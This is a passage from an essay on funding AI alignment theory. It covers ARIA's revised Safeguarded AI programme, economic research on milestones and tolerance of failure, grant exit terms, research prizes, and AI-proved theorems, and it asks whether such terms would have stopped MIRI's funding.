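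A year later, the forecast looked accurate for software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. By comparison, the seL4 proof and the tools for it took about 20 person-years. ARIA's organisation would have been about ten months old by October and would have struggled to stay ahead.

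The properties were narrower than full correctness. For one library, the result is that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Anthropic also worked with Theorem, so the project does not show what a general model would do without specialist help.

More importantly, finding proofs was only part of what ARIA wanted. The Anthropic result doesn't show whether general models can describe an electricity grid accurately, including what engineers don't know about it, or train a controller that performs well and is provably safe. A dedicated team might have made more difference on those tasks. By also dropping the second phase of applications, ARIA gave up its main chance to find out. It moved instead to cybersecurity, the area where the forecast has held up best.

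ARIA's reason for cancelling the award may also apply to the tools it chose to expand. Claude wrote those proofs about a year before ARIA's software is due to be finished. If AI companies can verify software with the tools they already have, they may not need new ones.

ARIA's answer is that better AI makes the tools more useful. When a machine can find proofs easily, the remaining risk is in the specification, because a correct proof of the wrong property gives no protection. People then need better ways to write and check specifications, which the interface work is meant to provide. This argument is convincing for the interfaces but weaker for the software that stores models and checks proofs, because AI companies have their own reasons to build that software. ARIA could treat the continued need for its own version as a premise and name the commercial or open-source product that would make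 it unnecessary.

### Can such a programme fail?

ARIA changed a good deal in two years.

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the AI | One non-profit adapts leading models | Mainly general models |
| First applications | Physical systems such as power grids | Secure software |
| Sign of success | AI beats existing operations in at least one area, and an organisation puts a system to real use | "Credible proof points" on important systems, and tools that make them possible |
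| Route to safer AI | Agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand attacks and accidents |

The change in the first row replaced one means with a cheaper one but kept the aim, so if the new means fails, anyone can still see that the aim was not met. The other changes altered the aim. ARIA no longer promises to try to put a verified controller to work on a power grid by 2027, so no one can now say that Safeguarded AI failed to do it. The new thesis also says that, if the programme succeeds, other people will build the most important applications after it ends. That may well be true of any good set of tools, but it means that most of the benefit would come after the programme is judged.

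ARIA would reply that keeping the 2024 aims would have been worse, because a programme that spends £18 million on abilities that AI companies are about to sell wastes its money even if it meets its plan. ARIA also announced both cancellations and gave a reason for each, whereas Open Philanthropy let its conditions for MIRI lapse without comment. The aims did not simply become easier, since the goal in both theses is to find applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and independent hackers are a harsher test than a simulated power grid.

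The worry remains that ARIA decides both when to change the programme's aims and whether it has met the new ones. It could reduce this problem by reporting on all the 2024 aims when the programme ends, including those it dropped. The original applications work was supposed to challenge the claim that businesses would not adopt AI with safety guarantees, and ARIA would have to say that it never tested that claim.

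The cybersecurity projects can fail on a smaller scale. Each team chooses a new target with ARIA every eight weeks, and ARIA expects to set more ambitious ones as AI improves. The team must declare its specification and the attacks its system is meant to withstand, and the Red Team then has a week to break the system. A team that loses cannot redefine that target afterwards, though it can pick an easier one for the next round. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can see whether the targets get harder. ARIA wants the Red Team's reports to be a credible external record of how each system held up, but it does not promise in its call to publish them.

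## Do milestones make research worse?

Critics of milestones say that researchers who expect to be judged early will choose problems they know they can finish, split one substantial result into several small ones so that they have something to show at each date, and keep quiet about the failure of their central idea until the next payment has arrived. A funder could then see every milestone met and still get less than if it had left the researchers alone.

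Extending existing work is often the safe choice in alignment theory. In spring 2016, for example, a MIRI researcher with a milestone due in June could have polished either of the two algorithms that led to logical induction. Trying to combine them was more valuable but might have produced nothing by the deadline.

Businesses provide some evidence for the first charge. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) cites a survey in which most financial executives said they would pass up a worthwhile project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. It also describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches. The bank set a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of the trials failed in the first year. The team's leader said the team was trying to sell itself to the bank and feared that too many failures would make it unwelcome. There is less direct evidence that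 researchers split results or hide refutations.

### Why ordinary rewards favour the safe method

In Manso's model, a researcher works for two periods, here taken as years, and each year ends in success or failure. Each year the researcher can use a conventional method, try a new one or idle. The funder sees only the outcome. Manso illustrates the model with these chances of success:

- The conventional method succeeds 50% of the time.
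- The new method has a 30% chance at first. If it succeeds in the first year, the estimate for the second rises to 70%. If it fails, the estimate drops to 13% and the researcher goes back to the conventional method.
- Idling succeeds 25% of the time, by luck.

Suppose a year's work by either method costs the researcher effort worth $10,000. The funder pays $40,000 for each success, which is just enough to make conventional work as attractive as idling. A researcher who uses the conventional method twice expects one success. A researcher who starts with the new method expects 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.86 successes, which lowers their expected pay by $5,600. Doubling the payment doubles that loss, so a funder cannot fix the problem by paying more for each success.

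The new method may still be better for the funder. It produces 0.2 fewer successes in the first year but 0.06 more in each later year (0.3 × 0.2), so it makes up the loss within four more years. A researcher whose pay depends on the next two years has no reason to care about gains after that.

Manso works out the cheapest contract that makes the new method worth trying. With the figures above, it compares with ordinary pay as follows.

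| First year | Second year | Ordinary pay | Manso's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | $80,000 | $133,000 |
| Success | Failure | $40,000 | 0 |
| Failure | Success | $40,000 | $47,000 |
| Failure | Failure | 0 | $7,000 |

An early success earns nothing by itself, because the conventional method produces early successes more often. The second year is more revealing, since a researcher who has succeeded with the new method has a 70% chance of doing so again, compared with 50% for the old one. An early failure earns about $7,000 because it is a sign of exploration, as the new method fails 70% of the time at first and the old one only 50%. But idling fails 75% of the time, so a payment for failure alone would reward idling. The large bonus for two successes discourages it, because someone who explores has a 21% chance of earning the bonus, compared with 12.5% for someone who idles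 for a year and then works.

This contract costs the funder about $47,000 on average, compared with $40,000 for ordinary pay. The funder needs to pay for failure only when the new method is especially likely to fail at first. Otherwise, rewarding late success is enough.

The funder also has to commit to both years at the start. With these figures, a series of one-year contracts could get the researcher to explore only if the new method took less than about 28% of the effort of the old one. A bonus for first-year success would encourage the researcher to use the conventional method, while a bonus for first-year failure would encourage them to do no work.

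Threatening to stop funding after an early failure discourages both idling and exploration. In this example, a funder who will stop after a first failure has to raise the payment for failing from about $7,000 to about $17,000 to keep the researcher interested in the new method.

In Manso's model, the researcher needs to know how the first year went to choose a method for the second, so reviews are essential. The damage comes from attaching a penalty to them. Manso also notes that a funder who could see exactly what the researcher did could pay for exploration directly. Theory funders can see only part of this, since they can read drafts and ask questions but may not recognise a promising attempt. For theorists on a salary, the closest equivalent to Manso's late reward is a renewal that depends on what they have achieved after several years.

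### Scientists with lenient first reviews

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) open *Incentives and Creativity* with this story and ask how many scientists would have taken the same risk. Capecchi said that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not found strong evidence in time.

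"Incentives and Creativity" compares NIH grantees with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research. A typical NIH project grant runs for three to five years, pays for experiments the applicant planned in advance, and stops if the renewal fails. Howard Hughes appoints people and lets them change direction. Appointments usually last five years, the first review is lenient, and an investigator who fails a review gets two more years of money to wind down or find another funder. For renewal, investigators submit only their five best papers from a period in which they publish 29 on average, so they have much less reason to split results across several papers.

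Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They chose prize winners because Howard Hughes investigators are already outstanding when they are appointed, which would make a random group of NIH scientists a poor comparison. They estimated each scientist's chance of selection from characteristics such as career age, type of laboratory, NIH funding and number of highly cited papers. They then dropped 49 people who had no counterpart in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators. Finally, they compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

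| Papers, by citations | Estimated effect of appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Top 25% | +31% |
| Top 5% | +55% |
| Top 1% | +97% |

The effect is largest for the most cited papers, as one would expect if the investigators took bigger risks, but the estimate is imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 23% to 215% for the top 1%, and a simpler before-and-after comparison without the weighting gives 44%. The investigators also moved further from their earlier topics, used newer scientific keywords, and were cited by a wider range of journals.

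Howard Hughes investigators also had more failures, meaning papers that did worse than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work. After appointment, they published about 35% more of these than the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues think this is hard to explain if Howard Hughes had merely picked the most talented people. But the investigators' total output was also about 25% higher than the comparison group's, so much of the increase in failures may come from publishing more. The increase in top papers is far too large for higher output to explain.

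Selection could still account for some of the gain. The jury may have recognised scientists who were about to branch out anyway, and weighting by past papers would not correct for that. Universities nominate investigators, so they could not put themselves forward, but adventurous students may have sought out their laboratories. Howard Hughes's generous research budgets are another explanation, and its investigators did not publish more per dollar than NIH scientists. Every investigator also received longer terms, lenient reviews, better feedback and freedom to change topic together, so no one can separate their effects.

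The investigators' output stayed close to the comparison group's for three years and pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder comparing the two groups after three years would have concluded that the extra freedom achieved nothing. Some investigators told Azoulay and colleagues that they waited until their first renewal to try something new, so even these terms did not make everyone feel safe right away.

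The Howard Hughes Medical Institute was lenient only at the first review, when about 16% of investigators lost their appointments and the number of papers they had published made no clear difference to who stayed. At the second review, 28% of the remaining investigators lost theirs, and publications mattered a great deal. Together these rates mean about two in five would lose support within two terms. The study therefore supports judging people late, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if nobody judged them at all.

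### The lemonade stand

An experiment can remove selection effects by assigning people to contracts at random. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso had people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Each round, participants chose a location, a price, a colour, and how much sugar and lemon to use. They had a letter from the previous manager, who recommended a recipe that worked fairly well in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but only with a very different recipe, so people who moved there usually lost money at first.

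The contracts differed in how they paid. In the last two, the experiment ended after ten rounds for anyone whose profits were below a threshold.

| Contract | Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | Players at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from rounds 11–20 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with a threat of termination | 47% | 45% |
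| The same, with a payment if terminated | 59% | 65% |

Players who earned nothing from the first ten rounds explored the most and did best. Their profit averaged 111 units a round, compared with 96 for players who earned a share from the beginning. They also kept better records, with 82% carefully tracking what they had tried, compared with 55% of players on a fixed wage. The fixed wage, which is the contract closest to an unconditional grant, left people free to explore but gave them less reason to do so systematically.

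The threat of termination cancelled nearly all the benefit of the forgiving contract, and a payment for those who were stopped restored part of it. The last column leaves out the players whom the rule stopped, who were 18% of those under the plain threat and 27% of those also offered the payment. Counting them as not having found the school lowers the figures to roughly 37% and just under 50%. Among all players after ten rounds, the payment's effect on location was too small to distinguish from chance, but it clearly led people to explore more.

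Players could reach the threshold by following the old manager's recipe, and Ederer and Manso point out that the harm from termination depends on this. If the test had been to report on two new locations by round ten, the same threat might have pushed people to explore. The research equivalent of their threshold is a milestone that a competent team can meet with familiar methods, such as a paper a year.

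The experiment is a limited guide to mathematics. A session took about an hour and paid about $24. The designers also made sure that a better location existed, whereas a theorist who abandons a familiar approach may find that every alternative is worse.

### Can a tolerant funder afford radical work?

Manso takes the project as given and asks how to motivate the person doing it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, ask which projects a funder that tolerates failure as a policy will start, and conclude that it will turn down the most experimental ones.

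*Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives an example that helps show why. A project costs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so funding it outright loses $1 million on average. An early experiment, costing a further $2 million, has a 10% chance of good news. The project would then succeed 10% of the time after good news and never after bad news. A funder who can stop after bad news expects to gain $6.9 million (0.1 × 89 − 2). A funder who has promised to continue regardless of the result expects to lose $3 million, and will decline.

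Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call a project more experimental if the result of its first stage changes its expected value more. A project can be very risky and still teach the funder nothing until the end, in which case the funder loses nothing by giving up the right to stop. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that, among projects with the same overall expected payoff, the more experimental ones are more likely to need a funder who is willing to stop.

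Researchers prefer a funder who will not stop funding them. If enough researchers do, all funders may become tolerant of failure to attract them, leaving nobody to back the most experimental ideas. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that this helps explain why venture capital in Europe and Japan has produced few radical companies, though their evidence is mainly anecdotal.

There is better evidence from venture capital that cheap early tests encourage funders to back less proven people. At one firm, the partners' ratings of new companies had a correlation of only 0.1 with how the companies eventually did. If even professionals can barely tell good projects from bad at the start, they have to learn by trying. After Amazon's cloud services made some kinds of software company much cheaper to launch, investors in those sectors backed younger founders, and fewer who had started a company before.

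The argument is weaker for charities, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf accept. Universities and governments can tolerate failure and still fund radical work because they do not need to make a profit. But a foundation has a limited budget. In the example, a funder with $31 million can pay for ten projects if it stops after bad news, at an average of $3.1 million each, but only two if it always continues, at $13 million each.

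A funder who gives every grantee five lenient years may be more reluctant to fund an unknown mathematician than one who can stop after a year, because it has more to lose. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute partly fits this pattern. It promised unusual freedom to people who already averaged 8.5 papers in the most cited 1%, more than twice as many as the comparison group.

According to Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, a promise to continue funding also creates value only when the money lost by continuing after bad news is less than the harm that stopping does to the researcher. In the example, continuing wastes $11 million, far more than any plausible harm to one person. A theorist may need only another year's salary. Stopping can waste research time worth much of that, as it did for Demski in 2024. The prospect of being stopped may also keep good people from applying. Tolerance is therefore much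 cheaper in mathematics than in drug development or rocketry.

### Why funders keep paying

The right to stop a grant is useful only if the funder will use it. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive who divides research money between two divisions of a company. Some students chose which division to support at the start, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then saw how the chosen division had performed over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two.

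Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million. The other groups, including students who saw the same poor results after someone else's choice, gave between about $8 million and $9.5 million. The two groups with bad news had the same information, including any sensible reason to help a struggling division, so the extra money came from having made the original choice. Staw called this escalating commitment and explained it as an attempt to justify the first choice.

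Later results are mixed. In 1993 Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek reported little sign of escalation in seven comparisons involving 365 people who made marketing decisions. In 2012 Sleesman and colleagues pooled several decades of experiments and concluded that responsibility for the first decision tends to increase commitment. People often resist this tendency. After one conversation, Dalrymple agreed to cancel a large part of a programme he had designed, and ARPA-E's projects were no more likely to end early after a change of manager.

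Funders can also have their own reasons to keep funding weak projects. According to Manso, partners in venture capital firms share in profits but bear little of the losses, so they gain from keeping weak companies alive. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also mention pet projects and the wish to seem friendly to founders. Programme officers at a foundation don't share in profits, but they do have reputations and working relationships with the people they fund.

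Escalation of commitment weakens the case for tolerating failure indefinitely. In Manso's model, the funder continues after an early failure because it decided in advance that doing so would encourage exploration. A funder who has become attached to a project may continue for no good reason and give the same explanation. Outsiders can tell the two apart only if the funder said at the start how long it would tolerate failure.

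### How much carries over to alignment theory?

The Howard Hughes result depends on citations, which are a poor measure of alignment theory. Few people work in the field, so a paper's citation count may depend mainly on whether one or two groups build on it. If a funder gave theorists five years of freedom and their citations doubled, that would show they had become more influential, but this could happen even if the field were pursuing the wrong ideas.

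There are also too few theorists to repeat the study on them. Even with 417 scientists, the study's estimate for the most cited papers ranged from a modest gain to a threefold increase. The 2026 agent foundations conference was planned for about 35 people. If a funder gave half of them lenient terms and half strict ones, the effect would have to be enormous to be distinguishable from luck.

Longer grants may also do less for theorists than for Howard Hughes investigators, who had university posts to return to. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham asked academic researchers how they would respond to hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks only if they had tenure, and the effects on research strategy were small. The study relied on survey answers rather than observed behaviour. But many alignment theorists have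 no permanent job, and someone who must find a new salary in two years has a reason to avoid risky work, whatever the current funder says about failure.

Lack of time is a more serious problem. Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead. At the 15% annual hazard used earlier, dangerous AI has a 45% chance of arriving within four years, before a similar gain would begin. Any results would then take more time to reach engineers. A funder who expects dangerous AI to be several decades away has good reason to copy Howard Hughes, but one who expects it in five years would probably not see the benefit.

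Manso's argument carries over better than the numbers do, because it needs only a safe option that produces early results more reliably than the risky one. Alignment theorists have that option whenever they can extend a known formalism. Many of them also care about the outcome, so they are less likely to idle than the agents in his model, and a funder can focus more on encouraging exploration. The harm from a milestone should then depend on whether safe work can satisfy it and on what happens to someone who misses it. Requiring a team to submit two papers by December, with renewal at stake, is close to Ederer and Manso's termination contract. If the milestone is instead to find out by December whether one method can do both, and to report the answer either way, the team has no reason to choose something easier or hide a refutation.

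Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's case for stopping early applies when a cheap first test is informative. Some theoretical questions allow such a test, because a counterexample can rule out an approach within weeks. AI systems that prove open conjectures are making these tests cheaper. When the question is still vague, stopping after a first year without results saves a salary but does little to separate good work from bad.

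## What should the exit terms of a theory grant say?

Many funders can stop a research grant whenever they like. Fewer set a date on which someone must decide whether to stop it, or tell the researchers what that decision will depend on. A page or two of terms can do both, and funders already use versions of several of these terms.

### The Alignment Project's agreement

The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund whose partners include ARIA, OpenAI and Anthropic. The partners awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which uses one standard agreement for all the projects it funds itself, whether theoretical or experimental.

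DSIT reviews each grant every month and pays in arrears. Either side may end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, without giving a reason. DSIT may also declare a default if it thinks the recipient has not made satisfactory progress, and may then demand back some or all of the money. If it thinks the recipient can fix the problem, it must first give them a reasonable chance to do so. After any review, DSIT may change the performance measures or the size of the grant, but the recipient may not change the funded work. The dispute procedure does not cover decisions to withhold money or end the grant.

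The Alignment Project's grant terms protect public money, but they fit mathematics poorly. Recipients fill in a table of milestones that includes how often, in weeks, each one will be measured. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that if a team cannot complete its project, the funders may stop paying or ask for a partial refund "unless valid reasons are provided". A proof that the goal is impossible ought to count as a valid reason, but a mathematician who finds one in the third month has no guarantee that it will, and so has some reason to keep quiet until the last payment. DSIT could fix this by stating that a refutation counts as completing the work.

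The end date probably matters more than any of these clauses. The institute recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly, and generally 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project. Few theory projects will fail visibly enough in six months for anyone to end them early. Most will stop because the money runs out. The institute has said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A team with a promising partial result could therefore reach its end date without anyone deciding whether the work should continue.

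### A set of model terms

The table gives wording for seven terms, with gaps for the funder to fill in.

| Term | Wording | Kind of exit criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | "We are funding this because we believe … . We will test that by … on … . If the test fails, funding ends." | Premise-based |
| Problem | "The question is … . The team settles it by proving … or by refuting it with … . Both count as success." | Result-based |
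| Review | "On … the judge will record the outcome as proved, refuted, restated or no result. After no result, funding ends unless the judge sees at least a …% chance of an answer by … ." | Result-based |
| Judge | "… took no part in making the grant, decides whether these conditions are met, and publishes the reasons." | Serves both kinds |
| Restatements | "The team may replace the question once, with new conditions and the same final date." | Result-based |
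| Cap | "We will spend no more than … on this question, including renewals." | Result-based |
| Ending | "Whenever funding ends, the team gets … months' notice on full pay to write up what it learned, including what failed." | Neither; it makes stopping less harmful |

**Premises.** This term helps keep the funder from forgetting why the grant made sense. Open Philanthropy, for example, never returned to its advisers' 2016 warning about deep learning in its later grant announcements. DSIT can end a grant for any reason without a premise clause, but nothing in its agreement prompts anyone to check whether the premises still hold.

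A stranger should be able to test whether an exit condition has been met. "AI is moving too fast" is too vague for that, but a stranger could check whether "five named forecasters give a median chance above 50% that dangerous AI will arrive within five years". That threshold is equivalent to a hazard of about 14% a year. But funders can list only the premises they have thought of. ARIA's open questions in 2024 did not include the pace of AI progress, which turned out to matter most. Either side should therefore be able to request a premise review between the scheduled dates.

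Exit terms should state what would count as proving or refuting the claim. This prevents later arguments about whether the team met its goal and lets researchers report a disproof without being penalized. It doesn't show that the question was worth asking, so the funder has to address relevance in the grant's premises, for instance by requiring that someone outside the team wants the result by a certain date.

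**Review.** Setting a single date when funding can stop guards against drift without the constant threat of stopping, which discourages people from exploring. The funder can still talk to the team every month. The percentage in the clause is the break-even point, which is the cost of the next stage divided by the value of an answer. If another year costs £300,000 and the funder would pay £1.2 million for an answer, the break-even point is 25%. The funder still has to judge the value of an answer, which is the hardest number to estimate.

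The NIH uses dates like this in its phased awards, which fund an exploratory phase and then, if the team meets milestones set in advance, a second one. According to *Phased and Transition Awards*, a guide from NINDS, the NIH's neurology institute, teams usually apply for the second phase 60 days before the first budget ends, so that successful teams have no gap in funding. Staff judge these applications without peer review, and meeting the milestones does not guarantee funding. Under an older procedure at NIAID, the NIH's infectious disease institute, staff could ask outside consultants whether a team had met its milestones, and then weighed the project's priority and the institute's budget. A team they turned down kept its award until the first phase ended.

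Pass rates in phased awards vary widely. *Research Support Networks for Substance Use Translational Research* describes a programme on substance use in which all ten projects reached the second phase. They may have earned it, since advisers helped them solve problems along the way and one team redesigned its whole strategy. *National Institutes of Health Blueprint Neurotherapeutics Network* describes a drug development programme in which only two of the 15 original projects had graduated by 2017 and three were still active. One team could not make a molecule that was both active and stable. Most theoretical projects will not fail that clearly. A funder should write down what share of its grants it expects to stop, because a review that every team passes does not help it decide which to continue.

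*The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience* reports that researchers with exploratory grants had to compete for the larger grant through peer review, and between 13% and 73% won it, depending on the type of grant. On the track with the 13% rate, 30% won some later NIH grant. A neuroscientist turned down by one programme can often apply to another, but an alignment theorist may have nowhere else to apply, so wrongly ending a grant does more harm in alignment.

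The exit terms should name an outside judge, because people who chose a project tend to keep funding it, and people who have moved on may forget to review it. When the UK AI Security Institute selected projects for its Alignment Project, each shortlisted applicant had a research sponsor who helped improve the proposal, and the institute kept that sponsor off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". After the award, though, the sponsor typically holds the monthly calls. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the Alignment Project's own team then checks the final report against the agreed outcomes.

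Good judges are scarce. Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer for MIRI's paper on reflection because so few people had the right background. A judge from outside the field may miss the point of the work, and one from inside may be a friend or rival of the grantee. Publishing the judge's verdict and estimated chance of success at least lets others check, after a few years, whether the judge's estimates were accurate.

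The exit terms should limit how often a team can restate its question. This closes a loophole in ARIA's theory call, which set no such limit. Under DSIT's terms, by contrast, only DSIT can change the work, and it may do so as often as it likes.

Allowing one restatement is a compromise. Suppose that 40% of sound projects and 70% of unsound ones need to restate their question in a given year. One restatement lowers a funder's belief that the project is sound from 40% to 28%. Two in a row lower it to 18%, below the 20% break-even point in the earlier gate example. With other figures, a funder might allow two. The judge must still decide whether a change is a restatement or just a clarification, and a team may start with a vague question so that it never has to use its allowance.

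A cap stops renewals from growing without a new case for the work, as Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI did. The cap should apply to the research question rather than to each contract, or the funder can avoid it by making a new grant. A team may reach the cap just before a breakthrough. If so, it can apply again as a newcomer would, and the funder has to compare the application with other uses of the money.

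DSIT gives six weeks' notice when it ends a grant and accepts no liability for redundancy costs. It can require the recipient to write a plan for closing the work or handing it over, but it sets aside no money for describing what went wrong. Three months' pay would make it easier for a funder to stop a grant, because stopping would do less harm to people it knows. It would also support the team while they write up the failure, giving other researchers a chance to learn from it. The pay can't guarantee a candid account. If the team thinks its results are dangerous, the funder may have to accept a confidential report to the judge, which the rest of the field couldn't learn from.

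### Could a prize replace the terms?

A funder that pays only for finished work needs no exit terms. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ideas about "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of training an AI system to truthfully report information it has that people cannot check. For example, the system may predict that someone will tamper with a security camera, while the footage looks normal to a human.

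The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offers a way to score partial progress. The centre listed the counterexamples that had defeated every earlier idea. An entrant won at least $5,000 for a training method that survived them all, so that breaking it would require a new counterexample. When the centre published a new counterexample in reply to an entry, later entries had to survive that too. An idea that was new to the centre and seemed promising enough could win $50,000.

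The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the top prize. The centre has since made a different open problem central to its own approach, how to formalise the "presumption of independence", roughly the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. The contest produced many ideas and a good deal of attention, but no solution, for less than the yearly cost of a small research group.

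The entrants carried the risk instead of the funder, and 141 of the proposals earned nothing. That is tolerable for a few weeks' work by people with other jobs, but a prize would not support someone through two years on a hard question. The centre also awarded the prizes at its own discretion, so it had no independent judge either. In 2016, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions once its own budget was secure. That order is about right, because prizes can add to salaries but can't replace them.

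### What changes when AI can prove theorems?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that they contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on nearly one in ten. The Xena Project (2026) found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

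Once AI makes theorems easier to prove, a proof is weaker evidence that a research programme is sound. Suppose that 60% of sound programmes and 20% of unsound ones used to prove their main theorem within a year. A funder who gave a programme a 40% chance of being sound would then have raised that to 67% after a proof, or lowered it to 25% after a year without one. If AI lifts those shares to 90% and 70%, a proof raises the chance only to 46%, but a year without one lowers it to 18%, so funders should give less weight to a proof and more to the lack of one.

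The choice of definitions matters more as a result. An AI model can prove a hundred theorems about a definition of "safe agent" that no possible agent meets, or that every agent meets. Lean will accept them all, because it checks only the proofs. A funder can ask the team to show one system that meets its definition and one that doesn't, and ask the judge to try to think of an obviously bad system that meets it. The strongest evidence for a definition is that another group has chosen to use it for its own purposes.

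Review dates can also come sooner, but only for the part of the work that AI speeds up. Under the basic stopping rule, raising the success rate from 0.25 to 1 a year moved the stopping date from 4.2 years to 2.5. Nobody has shown that AI finds good definitions as quickly as it finds proofs, so a team still looking for its question should not have its time cut by the same amount.

Before signing, the funder can run the best model it has access to on every conjecture in the proposal for a few days. If the model proves one, the team can build on that proof and should not be paid for proving it again. If the model refutes one, the team avoids a year of work on it. The remaining milestones will be harder, and the funder will have a baseline for judging what the team adds. The judge can repeat this at each review.

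### Two grants with the terms filled in

The two grants below are invented. The first team works on a gap in logical induction, whose guarantees hold only in the long run. The second team wants a language like the one in ARIA's theory call, with the three properties from the earlier pump example.

| Term | Three people seeking a theory of bounded reasoning, £300,000 a year | Five people defining a modelling language, £600,000 a year |
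|---|---|---|
| Premises | Dangerous AI is probably more than five years away. Five named forecasters answer every March; stop if their median chance of an earlier arrival exceeds 50%. | Engineers can't do this with existing languages. In month 3, outsiders try to describe ten test systems in them; stop if they manage eight. By month 9, two outside groups must agree in writing to try the new language. |
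| Question | Can a reasoner with limited computing time come with an error limit that people can calculate? | Can one language describe systems with both random and unknown parts, and keep risk limits valid when engineers join the parts? |
| Proved if | The team gives a program and a Lean proof that its average error on an agreed class of questions falls below an agreed level within an agreed running time. | The team proves the three properties in Lean, and outside engineers use the language to describe eight of the ten test systems. |
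| Refuted if | Someone proves that no program can do this. | Someone proves that the properties conflict. |
| Review | Month 12, with a final date in month 24. After no result, continue only if the chance of an answer is at least 25%. | Month 9 for the properties and month 18 for the test systems. |
| Judge | A learning theorist from outside alignment | A safety engineer, with a mathematician to advise |
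| Restatements | One, by month 12 | One for the properties, none for the test systems |
| Cap | £600,000, plus notice | £900,000, plus notice |
| Ending | Three months' notice on full pay (£75,000) | Three months' notice on full pay (£150,000), with the unfinished language published under an open licence |

If the reasoning group shows in month 8 that no program can meet its conditions, the judge records a refutation. The group keeps the rest of its first year's money and counts as having delivered when it proposes its next question. If the language team proves all three properties on time, but in month 18 the engineers can describe only four of the ten systems, funding ends even though every theorem is correct.

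The language grant is much easier to judge, because outsiders choose the test systems and the team cannot simplify them. The reasoning grant depends on the "agreed class of questions". An ordinary calculator would pass if the class is too easy, and the grant is sure to fail if the class is too hard. The "agreed level" matters too, since a program that answered "50%" to everything would also have a calculable error. The judge should approve both the class and the level before funding starts, but may still get them wrong.

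### Would these terms have stopped MIRI?

These terms would not have worked with general support. Suppose instead that Open Philanthropy had begun making project grants for MIRI's theoretical work in 2016, in roughly the amounts it actually gave. The table shows when several versions of the terms would have triggered.

| Term | When it would have triggered | Would that have been a false stop? |
|---|---|---|
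| A June 2016 deadline for combining MIRI's two algorithms, with no extension | June 2016 | Yes. MIRI announced logical induction that September. |
| A premise that agent foundations is relevant to reducing risk, tested after two years | September 2018, if the judge agreed with most of the advisers | Disputed |
| A $5 million cap | February 2019 | Disputed |
| A final date two years into the 2017 research directions | Late 2019 | Probably not |
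| A premise that deep learning will not soon lead to transformative AI | Unknown, because Open Philanthropy set no threshold | Unknown |

The June deadline shows the danger of a strict result-based criterion. The review clause might have prevented the mistake, because a judge who understood the two algorithms could have concluded that the team had a fair chance of combining them. A less expert judge would have found the two papers unremarkable.

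A stop in September 2018 would have come before Open Philanthropy gave $10.4 million of its $14.6 million total. It would also have put the agent foundations team's later work at risk, including Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Whether that makes it a false stop depends on how much those theories are worth, and people who know them well still disagree about that. The cap would have taken effect a few months later and raises the same question.

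The choice of judge would have mattered more than the wording of the terms. Agent foundations might well have passed if the enthusiastic reviewer of 2017 had judged it, and would probably have failed with a typical adviser as judge. Written terms would not have settled who was right, but MIRI would have known in advance who would decide and when.

The terms look most useful for the 2017 directions. With a final date, Soares would have had to show a result or lose the grant before Open Philanthropy made its largest award. MIRI gave up on the directions a year later, although many of its staff still had some hope for the theory. "Probably not a false stop" means only that the people running the project later agreed with the decision to stop. A write-up clause would have helped more than an earlier stop, because outsiders might have learned why the project failed.

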